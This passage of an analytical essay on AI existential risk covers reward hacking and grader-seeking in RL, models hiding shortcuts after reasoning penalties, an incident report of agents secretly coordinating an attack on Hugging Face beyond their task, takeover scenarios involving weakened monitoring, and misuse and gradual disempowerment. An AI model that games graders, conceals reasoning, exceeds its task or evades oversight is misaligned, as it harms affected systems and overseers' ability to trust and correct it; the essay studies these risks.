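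One failure can also cause another. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Flawed tests had apparently taught both models to care more about graders in general, so errors in the training signal had changed what they aimed for.

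### Repairs that make another failure worse

The standard remedy for a wrong goal is more varied training. If the coin is sometimes on the left, running right no longer reliably earns reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training also favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. A trick for one type of puzzle earns reward only on that puzzle, whereas working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward on every task. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model of the same process, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

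A trait can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait became more common merely because it was correlated with good answers, although the reward function ignored it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar mathematics to 318 training runs. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, its log-odds L, the logarithm of π/(1 − π), change at roughly the rate

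dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π),

where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives and κη is a constant for the training method. With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts starts to spread about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. To predict how common a behaviour will become, developers need to know both how common it was before RL and how well it pays.

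The same process can therefore spread cheating, flattery or honesty. In that sense many alignment failures have a common cause, but removing the reward for one leaves the rewards for the others in place.

Google found by accident that penalising a model for taking shortcuts can lead it to hide them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which such a penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so much of the apparent improvement was concealment. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) compares this to natural selection, since hidden misbehaviour survives training when only visible misbehaviour loses reward, even if the model has no plan to deceive anybody. Yudkowsky had warned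 of this effect in 2022, in item 27 of his list.

A penalty meant to stop shortcuts made the model harder to check. This suggests that the failures are not all one fault, because if they were, a repair aimed at one should help with the others. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning because doing so can make them harder to check. *Fixed or just hidden?* cites earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who concluded that developers may have to accept somewhat worse performance to keep reasoning they can monitor.

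### Does good behaviour carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had some success getting good behaviour to carry over to situations quite different from the training. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

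OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, broadly improved performance on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

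Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), where he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's general assessment rather than the result of a single experiment, but it is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most direct form of training also had a narrow effect. The content of the training apparently matters more than how closely it resembles the test.

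If developers can reliably produce broad carry-over, one success will prevent many failures. If it is usually narrow, every new setting is another chance to fail, and there are far more than five possible failures. None of these experiments involved a system that could have overpowered its developers, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

The five failures are probably related but distinct. A wrong signal can produce a wrong goal, which explains much of the deception and poor generalization. The best evidence that the failures are partly separate is that a remedy for one can worsen another, as in Google's accident and the prediction about varied training. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent, or to expect one simple fix for all of them.

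### Overlapping items and the one that remains

The same objection applies to the lists. Items 21 and 22 of *AGI Ruin* reach the same conclusion, that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Items 6, 7, 11 and 30 all concern the difficulty of using an AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* groups the list under four headings, while MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives ten reasons instead.

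Many items also share the assumption that AI progress will be fast. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* pointed out that many alignment researchers expect slower progress, with plenty of early evidence of misalignment and some smaller disasters before any AI can destroy the world. If they are right, no single project would have to save everyone with one decisive act, and several items would become much weaker at once.

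Other conditions may already hold. Soares required people working on alignment to be closely involved in building AGI, and leading companies now publish alignment research on their own models. Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which researchers found a model's internal representation of its grader and changed the model's behaviour by altering that representation. This is far from knowing whether a system is planning to kill people, but it counts against Yudkowsky's claim, in item 25, that nobody has any idea what is going on inside these systems.

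Some conditions are easy to meet once others hold. An organisation that can tell real alignment solutions from fake ones can probably recognise warning signs too. If 12 of Soares's 16 conditions were already met or followed from the other four, and those four were independent and each 87% likely, the chance of meeting all 16 would rise from about 11% to about 57%.

The usual reply is that one unsolved problem is enough to cause catastrophe, so Yudkowsky can admit, as he does, that some of his analysis must be mistaken without giving up the conclusion. This is a fair answer to someone who refutes a few items and declares alignment solved. But it works only if solving the remaining problem is necessary for survival and that problem is likely to stay unsolved.

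The strongest candidate for a technical alignment failure is probably the difficulty of telling whether a model behaves well because it shares its developers' aims or because it expects a grader to approve. Højmark and colleagues have a way to measure the difference, but they also found models that recognised similar tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. Measuring reward-seeking does not remove it. When both kinds of model earn the same reward, training does not favour the kind developers want.

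## Whether one misaligned system among many is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would defeat humanity. By the time such a system exists, however, people might have thousands of aligned AI systems to help them. The one-system claim is that a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe even if most AI is aligned. If that is true, developers cannot close the misalignment route by aligning most systems, and a company that aligns its own models is still at risk from other developers' mistakes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *How rogue AIs may arise* that people who knew how to build safe superintelligent AI might still be unable to stop others from building dangerous AI.

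The claim that one misaligned system among many is enough needs three premises. Attack must be easier than defence in at least one area where a successful attack would be irreversible. The misaligned system must get a chance to act before anyone notices the problem and switches it off. And the aligned systems must be too slow, too restricted or too little trusted to stop it.

### Attack and defence

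The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* starts from the old problem that defenders must protect many weak points while an attacker needs only one. Its "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is almost true by definition, so the argument depends on whether such a domain exists. The post suggests that making an extremely deadly biological weapon might be one.

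Suppose an attacker could win in any of five domains, each protected by three independent layers of defence. If each layer fails 20% of the time, the attacker wins in a given domain with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and in at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4%. If one domain has only a single layer, the overall probability rises to 1 − 0.992⁴ × 0.8, or about 23%, and nearly all the danger comes from that domain. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, though it describes its ratings as speculative.

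Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company's AI can protect its clients' computers but can do little on anyone else's. A police AI must wait for a crime and stay within its own territory, and an army's AI that acts abroad might start a war. Some owners would refuse to let anyone shut down their AI, because they thought it harmless or even wanted it to take over. A misaligned system, by contrast, can use stolen money and computers. But defenders have legal access to money and staff and the cooperation of the authorities, and governments could loosen the rules after a serious attack. The post concludes that the balance is uncertain.

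It describes two ways a misaligned system might attack. The system might make itself useful throughout the economy and hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Or it might attack early, from inside the laboratory, because it expected its developers to replace it within months. Waiting would make the system more powerful but give people longer to discover what it was doing.

### Systems that check one another

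In a comment on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a future that its four safeguards do not clearly cover. Many superhuman AIs exist, some or all of them are misaligned, and people have completely lost control of some of them. Humanity survives because any AI that tried to take over would face others about as powerful as itself. Dung suggests that no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe for similar reasons: no individual is capable of it, and large groups who wanted to kill or permanently suppress everyone else would find it hard to coordinate. This scenario requires enough powerful AIs and little coordination among them.

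Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they would gladly add this as a fifth survival story, and they offered a simple model to support it. Suppose, for example, that superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. If a single AI ends up in charge, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many AIs, about 30% of them are aligned. Provided that the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get about 30% of the available resources, and humanity survives. The expected share of resources is the same in both cases, but anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the guaranteed share.

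They also give three reasons why the model might be too optimistic. The AIs might fight. Aligned AIs might be less capable because safety requires trade-offs, which would weaken their bargaining position. And misaligned AIs might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, which is the one-system claim. The model therefore assumes that this claim is false and cannot be used to refute it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether one dominant AI or many would be better for humanity.

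In the most extreme version of Dung's story, where none of the AIs is aligned, the model gives people no share at all. Rival AIs would have a reason to stop any one of them from ruling alone, but not necessarily to stop one another from pushing people aside. The comparison with humans is weak here because people who resist a would-be tyrant are among the potential victims. A balance of power among AIs protects people only if some of the powerful ones want people to survive, or if attacking people would threaten the other AIs too.

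The balance might also be temporary. O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, in *Paths to failure*, propose a "singleton attractor hypothesis" that all AI systems eventually converge on a single goal, because the system that improves fastest leaves the others behind and has nothing to gain from cooperating with less intelligent rivals. Small differences in speed can add up. If two AIs start equal and one doubles its capability every five months while the other takes six, the faster one will be four times as capable after five years.

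The hypothesis does not imply that the winner would be misaligned. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that it would be misaligned, but only by assuming that people will build uncontrollable AI before they know how to align it. The one-system claim is about a world where most AI is aligned. In that world, the system that improves fastest would probably be aligned too, unless alignment slowed it down.

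### Flawed attackers and early warnings

Some sceptics accept that rogue systems will appear but expect the early ones to fail. All complex software and all human minds have flaws, so an AI probably would too, especially when attempting something it had never practised, such as conquering the planet. Its plans would need experiments, which take time and might give it away. Some AIs would attack too early, perhaps because they feared being beaten by a rival, as Sotala suggested, and would lose. People would respond with better security and more alignment research. If defences improved faster than attackers did, no AI would ever be able to win.

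This is a good reason to doubt that the first misaligned system would succeed. But it depends on early failures being visible and survivable, and on people responding well to them. Companies also have commercial reasons to train AI in many of the skills a takeover would require, including planning, computer security, persuasion and running large organisations. And since a catastrophe does not require a decisive strategic advantage, a flawed attacker might still cause one.

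### How large a minority defenders can withstand

The size of the misaligned minority matters as well as the relative cost of attack and defence. Let m be the share of all AI capability that belongs to the largest group of misaligned systems acting together. Let r be the amount of capability that defenders need to stop one unit of attack, and let u be the fraction of the remaining capability that they can actually use, given the law and their owners' wishes. In this simple model, the defence holds if

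u(1 − m) ≥ rm, which means that m ≤ u/(u + r).

If defence takes the same resources as attack and defenders can use everything they have, they can withstand a misaligned minority of up to 50%. If defence takes ten times the resources, the limit falls to about 9%. If defenders can also use only a fifth of their capability, it falls to about 2%. These figures are also illustrative. With a contagious weapon, defence might take so many more resources than attack that even a tiny minority would win. In a long struggle for control of factories and computers, defence might take no more resources than attack, and a single system would probably lose.

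Whether misaligned systems act together can matter as much as how many there are. If misaligned systems have 10% of AI capability but are split evenly into ten groups with conflicting goals, each group has only 1%, and the other nine might help stop it.

The formula assumes that ability adds up, so that ten weak systems equal one strong one, which may be wrong. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* distinguishes conflicts in which a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a vast disadvantage in resources from those in which the side with more resources reliably wins. In the first kind, a thousand aligned systems might lose to one that was slightly cleverer. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs would not need superior intelligence, because AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources. But that argument requires many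 AIs to cooperate, so it supports a different claim from the one about a single system.

### Copies that share the same faults

"One system" can mean one running copy of a model or the model itself, which might have millions of copies. O'Connell and colleagues count any number of AIs as one if they all pursue the same goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the similarity of AI systems as a reason not to rely on a balance of power between them. People differ enormously, but AI companies use broadly similar training and alignment methods, which might all fail in the same way. Most AI systems might also derive from a very small number of base models, because training is so expensive. Amodei adds that even a small misaligned minority might be able to exploit technologies that favour attack.

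Shared faults make it less likely that any copy of an AI system is misaligned, but more likely that most are. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and each has a 1% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned copies is ten, whether or not they share faults. If their faults are independent, at least one copy will almost certainly be misaligned, but a misaligned majority is practically impossible. If every copy has the same faults, there is a 99% chance that none is misaligned and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

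So shared faults make people much safer if one misaligned copy is enough for catastrophe, but they make catastrophe far more likely if it requires a majority. They also undermine the bargaining model of Cappelen and colleagues, because when either all the AIs are aligned or none are, a 30% chance of alignment is again a 30% chance of getting everything, and having many AIs is no safer than having one.

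Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, because copies of the same model can behave differently in different situations. One copy might behave badly only because it was given an impossible task, while the others never get such a task.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence of how such copies behave when they can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found an unauthorised way to exchange messages.

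About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Among the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

The agents divided up the work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting people, but none did.

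The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They had already discovered how to work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and about 60 were motivated mainly by it. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar. An AI tool made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

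The attack suggests that Dung's condition, that AIs do not coordinate much, could easily fail. More than 50 agents were exchanging messages within about three hours of the first one, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. But nearly all of them were copies of one model with similar tasks and the same obstacle. Dung's story relies on rivals with conflicting goals, and there were none here. A researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the main message board, and the investigation does not establish how many of them would have joined the attack if they had.

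The transcripts were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out, especially because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Anyone who uses copies of a model to guard against other copies will face the same doubt.

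The incident is limited evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they rarely considered how to avoid detection by people. One agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. OpenAI had also switched off safety filters for the test that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

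The incident also didn't test whether aligned AI can stop misaligned AI. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on July 12. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs, but don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, Cotra felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In the explanation Cotra added at readers' request, agents would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which Cotra thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They would then weaken the company's monitoring, bring in newer and more capable models, and gradually gain control of its AI research. By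 that time governments and armies might depend on the company's systems, which would give the agents a way to seize power by force.

The 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and all the irreversible steps are still to come. Cotra's scenario also depends on newer models joining the hidden operation instead of reporting it. A company with some models that reliably report such activity would have a defence even if its other models were misaligned, but the reporting models must not share the faults that led the others to cooperate.

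## Catastrophe from AI that obeys its users: misuse, competition and gradual loss of influence

If developers solved the alignment problem and every AI system did what its owner wanted, people could still misuse AI, use it against one another, or let it replace them. Premise 2 of the argument from many routes is true only if each of these would end in an existential catastrophe even then.

An obedient system may still refuse some requests. For example, a chatbot that declines to help a customer design a weapon is doing what the company that trained it wants. So misuse is still possible for people who control a powerful system themselves or get one from a developer that permits harmful uses.

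### Recipes for ruin

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) concerns technology in general. It holds that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless people first became much better at policing and governing its use. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) puts the idea more simply, as the existence of a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and use, and able to end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Nielsen thinks that people pay too much attention to whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) will obey, and that the fundamental danger is the power it gives to whoever directs it.

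The argument needs four premises:

1. Nature permits at least one recipe for ruin.
2. Superintelligent AI would help people find it and would put it within reach of small groups.
3. Somebody with access would use it.
4. Nobody could stop them, or protect most people, in time.

Nobody yet knows of such a recipe, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The test shows that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility, and AI might uncover others ten or a hundred times faster than people do. The test is weaker evidence that a recipe for ruin exists, since only a very rich state could have built that bomb.

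The second premise rests on the claim that deep knowledge is useful for both good and harmful purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but Nielsen expects armies, companies and open-source groups to build versions with fewer restrictions. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology. Unlike facts about nature, social agreement about what a model should refuse to reveal differs between groups and changes over time.

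As for the third premise, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientists, and its leaders tried to end the world. They failed, and most groups with such aims have been less competent. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence these groups have lacked. States might also want a doomsday weapon as a threat. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders were killed.

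Nielsen acknowledges that sceptics have their best reply to the fourth premise. Governments can control equipment, suppliers can screen orders, police can watch likely attackers, and all of them would have superintelligent help. People have dealt with thousands of innovations by fixing problems as they arose. When people learned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, for example, governments restricted those chemicals by treaty.

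Nielsen answers that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt. A new weapon can appear as fast as research allows, but defence often requires changes throughout society. People deal with fire by changing buildings, materials and laws, because nobody can make a match that is unable to start a dangerous fire. As of 2014, this cost the United States more than $300 billion a year. The comparison supports both sides, because fire safety works but is expensive and slow to build.

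The risk from a new weapon depends heavily on how long a defence takes to arrive. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year until then. The total risk is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵) if the defence takes five years, and about 1% if it takes six months. Obedient AI would make people safer if it shortened this delay enough. Nielsen's evidence that it won't comes mostly from institutions that didn't have such AI to help them, although even a superintelligent adviser can't rebuild every city as quickly as it can design a weapon.

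In the later essay, Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 no country could have threatened humanity's existence. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026 bioengineering plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

Destruction can change the world without being an existential catastrophe. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand that also covers events that "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. If a weapon killed 90% of humanity, about 800 million people would survive, roughly as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. They could probably rebuild eventually, unless war, hunger or further attacks killed them too. So this kind of misuse leads to existential catastrophe only if the weapon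 kills almost everybody or the survivors never recover.

### Permanent power for a few

One defence against such attacks is to watch everyone. Nielsen notes that surveillance has been important to nuclear safety, aviation safety and much else, but that it gives the watchers power over the watched. A government able to find every potential terrorist could also find every opponent. This would make the other form of misuse easier, in which a small group seizes power and keeps it.

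Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak a plan, and workers can strike. AI that obeyed a usurper could replace all of these people and also make the regime last longer. Dictatorships often end when the ruler dies, the generals quarrel or the economy falls behind, but an obedient system could go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death.

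For this to be enough to cause a catastrophe, one group must have much stronger AI than everyone else, or secretly control the systems that armies and governments rely on. The group must succeed before others can organise against it, and it must rule the whole world, because a tyranny in one country would leave other countries free to compete with it and perhaps outlast it.

One objection is that the group's opponents, such as courts, police forces, rival companies and foreign governments, could use their own obedient AI to discover the plot. This is persuasive if many people have systems of similar strength, but much less so if one company or government has exclusive use of the best ones. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people may not see such a coup coming until it is too late to stop it.

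Some human beings would still be in charge, so the claim that the result would be an existential catastrophe also needs an argument. It would be one if everyone else permanently lost control of the future. A ruler who later restored elections would not have caused an existential catastrophe, however many people had suffered in the meantime.

### War between states with obedient AI

Two competing states might each use AI only for their own security and still end up in a war that destroys both.

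But rivals with obedient AI can bargain. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement is usually better for both. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units of value for each side. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first state and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. Both would do better with any settlement that gives the first state more than 40 units and less than 80.

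*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives further reasons for optimism. Few people would have to agree, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and they could ask honest AI advisers where their rivalry was heading. History is also somewhat encouraging. As Nielsen observes, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

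But bargaining can fail even if both sides understand the situation perfectly. Suppose the second state is about to finish an AI system that will raise its own chance of winning from 40% to 90%. War will then be worth 90 − 20 = 70 to it, so it will have no reason to leave the first state more than 30. It can promise more, but the first state can't enforce the promise. Attacking now is worth 40 to the first state, which is more than the 30 it can expect if it waits, so it attacks. This can happen even if every AI system involved gives sound advice and follows its orders.

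Inspections might solve this problem by letting each side check what the other's AI would do, but the same post describes two obstacles. One country's AI would have to examine all of a rival system's training data and code to verify it. The rival would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets, and could rule this out only by inspecting that AI first. A firm commitment might also require both countries to hand their military power over to AI, which they could be unwilling to do.

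Obedience might even remove a safeguard. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange on separate occasions. An AI that followed procedure in either man's place might not have prevented one.

It is less clear that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. Nielsen notes that experts disagree about whether even a major nuclear exchange could destroy humanity. A war fought with much more advanced weapons might do so, or it might leave a winner who ruled the world permanently, the same outcome as a successful seizure of power. This route can therefore cause an existential catastrophe on its own if bargaining fails and either the weapons are destructive enough or the victory is complete enough.

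### Production that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, described a slower form of competition in 2021, which he called the "production web". In this scenario, companies hand their management over to AI because those that do grow faster. They trade more and more with one another, so that mines supply factories that make mining equipment. Each AI pursues the aims its company gave it, but together the companies use up land, water or air that people need, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

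But the people who own these companies don't want to starve. If they asked an obedient AI whether their company was making the planet uninhabitable, it would tell them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for concrete examples of strong incentives to do things that harm humans, such as stopping food production, and finds the pressures in those examples unconvincing.

Knowing about the harm may not be enough to stop it. Suppose 1,000 companies can each gain 1 unit by using a process that does 5 units of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 owners. An owner whose company uses the process gains 1 unit and bears only 0.005 units of the damage it does. If every company uses it, each owner gains 1 unit and loses 5. An AI that served one owner faithfully would recommend the process as long as it was legal.

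Governments exist partly to deal with such problems, and they can pass laws against the process. The production web therefore leads to catastrophe only if governments fail to act in time, either because they are competing with one another or because they no longer answer to people. The gradual erosion route covers the second possibility.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that societies serve human interests partly because they can't run without humans. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means of control. A less visible one is that companies, cultures and states depend on people's participation, and AI could remove that dependence in all three:

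- In the economy, AI does the work, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions.
- In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch. Until now, ideas that made their followers unable to work or survive tended to disappear. Once AI does the work, such ideas can spread without making a society poorer.
- A state that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers, and has less reason to care what they want.

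Each loss can make the others worse. Economic power shapes culture and politics, so people who lose their income may also lose their say over what others read and which laws pass. A government that doesn't need them is less likely to protect the income they have left. And if AI produces most of the culture, people may come to see handing over control as sensible, which would speed up the change in the economy and the state.

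thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers this a major threat even in worlds that would otherwise have survived the faster and more dramatic ones, and knows of no good solution. That is the claim of sufficiency which the argument from many routes needs.

The main objection is that some people will remain in control if AI is aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people who no longer earn wages can still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. People with money would also decide which cultural products succeeded. This would leave a great deal of power with a few owners, executives and officials, but the post argues that there is little reason to think they would lose it too. Its guess is that scenarios in which everybody is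 disempowered despite technical alignment are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British state does many things in the name of the king, who has little say in them. The office that collects his "revenue and customs" descends from the collectors of medieval kings, who could decide what to collect and how to spend it. Likewise, people might own shares or hold high office without controlling anything. Property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so if the state stops serving people, their savings will not protect them.

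Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, and later kings gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to others. By analogy, AI would first have to take some countries by force, which sounds more like an ordinary takeover. I think the example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they lose power without noticing.

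Much of this disagreement is about whom an obedient AI obeys. Kulveit expects government systems to serve the state as an institution, so that officials end up approving whatever the systems propose. People would then lose influence gradually, even though no AI had disobeyed. If the systems served a particular president instead, a republic would turn into a personal dictatorship, which would be a slower kind of power seizure. The post's author asks why officials whose systems served the state wouldn't see what was happening and change the systems' instructions.

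One possible answer, which the post develops, is that people may not want to know. Companies could build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and governments could favour systems that justify their policies. Nobody would then hear the warning in time, and the few who insisted on honest advice might control less than 1% of the world's wealth. The author found this more convincing than expected but still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful about anything people can check, and that truthfulness might extend to what they can't check.

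### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, so people appear as passive onlookers. Technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that the same loss of influence would happen everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of its companies.

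This is a good reason to expect conflict, but not to expect the resistance to succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Later labour movements won a great deal by striking, but strikes worked because factories needed workers, and they would be useless in an economy that didn't. Jedlička also expects some people to defend the new order because their livelihoods depend on it, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt.

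People can reverse slow harm only while they still have the means to do so. If their share of economic and political power fell by 5% a year, it would drop below half after 14 years and to about a tenth after 45, though no single year's loss would look decisive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, would oppose it. If those systems obeyed their owners, the opposition would have to come from the owners, or from institutions that had come to act without them.

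### The dispute over *What Failure Looks Like*

Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) is an earlier account of gradual loss of control, and *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* presents the work of Kulveit and colleagues as further grounding for it. In the first part of the essay, AI makes society extremely good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, and these diverge from what people really want. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence, and humanity goes out "with a whimper". In the second part, some systems seek influence for its own sake, and a shock sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover.

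One critic gave the two parts together less than a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The critic argued that each AI would run only a small part of the world, and that the systems would have different goals and enter service years apart. Their failures would therefore be scattered, and regulators could learn from each one. For example, if an automated company used too much oxygen, an automated newspaper would report it. The critic also argued that isolated peoples who hardly use modern technology would survive its breakdown.

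A commenter put the figure at about 90%, arguing that humans have wiped out many species without a master plan, by changing the world for their own purposes. Another pointed out that the newspaper would be no help once people had lost control of the media and government. A third said that a permanently bad society would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. The critic became less confident but still thought the risk was small.

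The two figures differ by a factor of 900 mainly because the critic assumed that institutions would keep working despite occasional AI failures, while the commenter assumed that powerful systems indifferent to people would already be in control. The essay is weak evidence for a separate route to catastrophe. Christiano wrote it to describe what happens if people fail to make AI try to do what they want, and he later said that misaligned power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Most of the probability of the scenario he describes therefore belongs to the misalignment route.

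### Accumulating damage

The accumulative hypothesis in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes mounting disruptions that end in collapse rather than a stable world without human influence. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and governments watch everyone. Each problem makes the others worse. Surveillance, for example, provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

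The hypothesis does not depend on misalignment, since every system in this story could be obeying somebody. But several of its parts are cases of misuse, and Kasirzadeh calls the story a "perfect storm", a term for manageable problems that become disastrous in combination. If that description is right, solving a few of the problems might prevent the collapse, and the scenario is more a mix of routes than a separate route that is sufficient for catastrophe.

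The collapse would also have to be permanent. Europe recovered from the fall of the western Roman Empire, although it took centuries. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor but may together do irreversible harm. The comparison shows how small harms can add up, but not that the survivors of a collapse would never rebuild.

### What each route needs

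With obedient AI, each route needs something more before it ends in existential catastrophe:

| Route | What it needs in order to suffice | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
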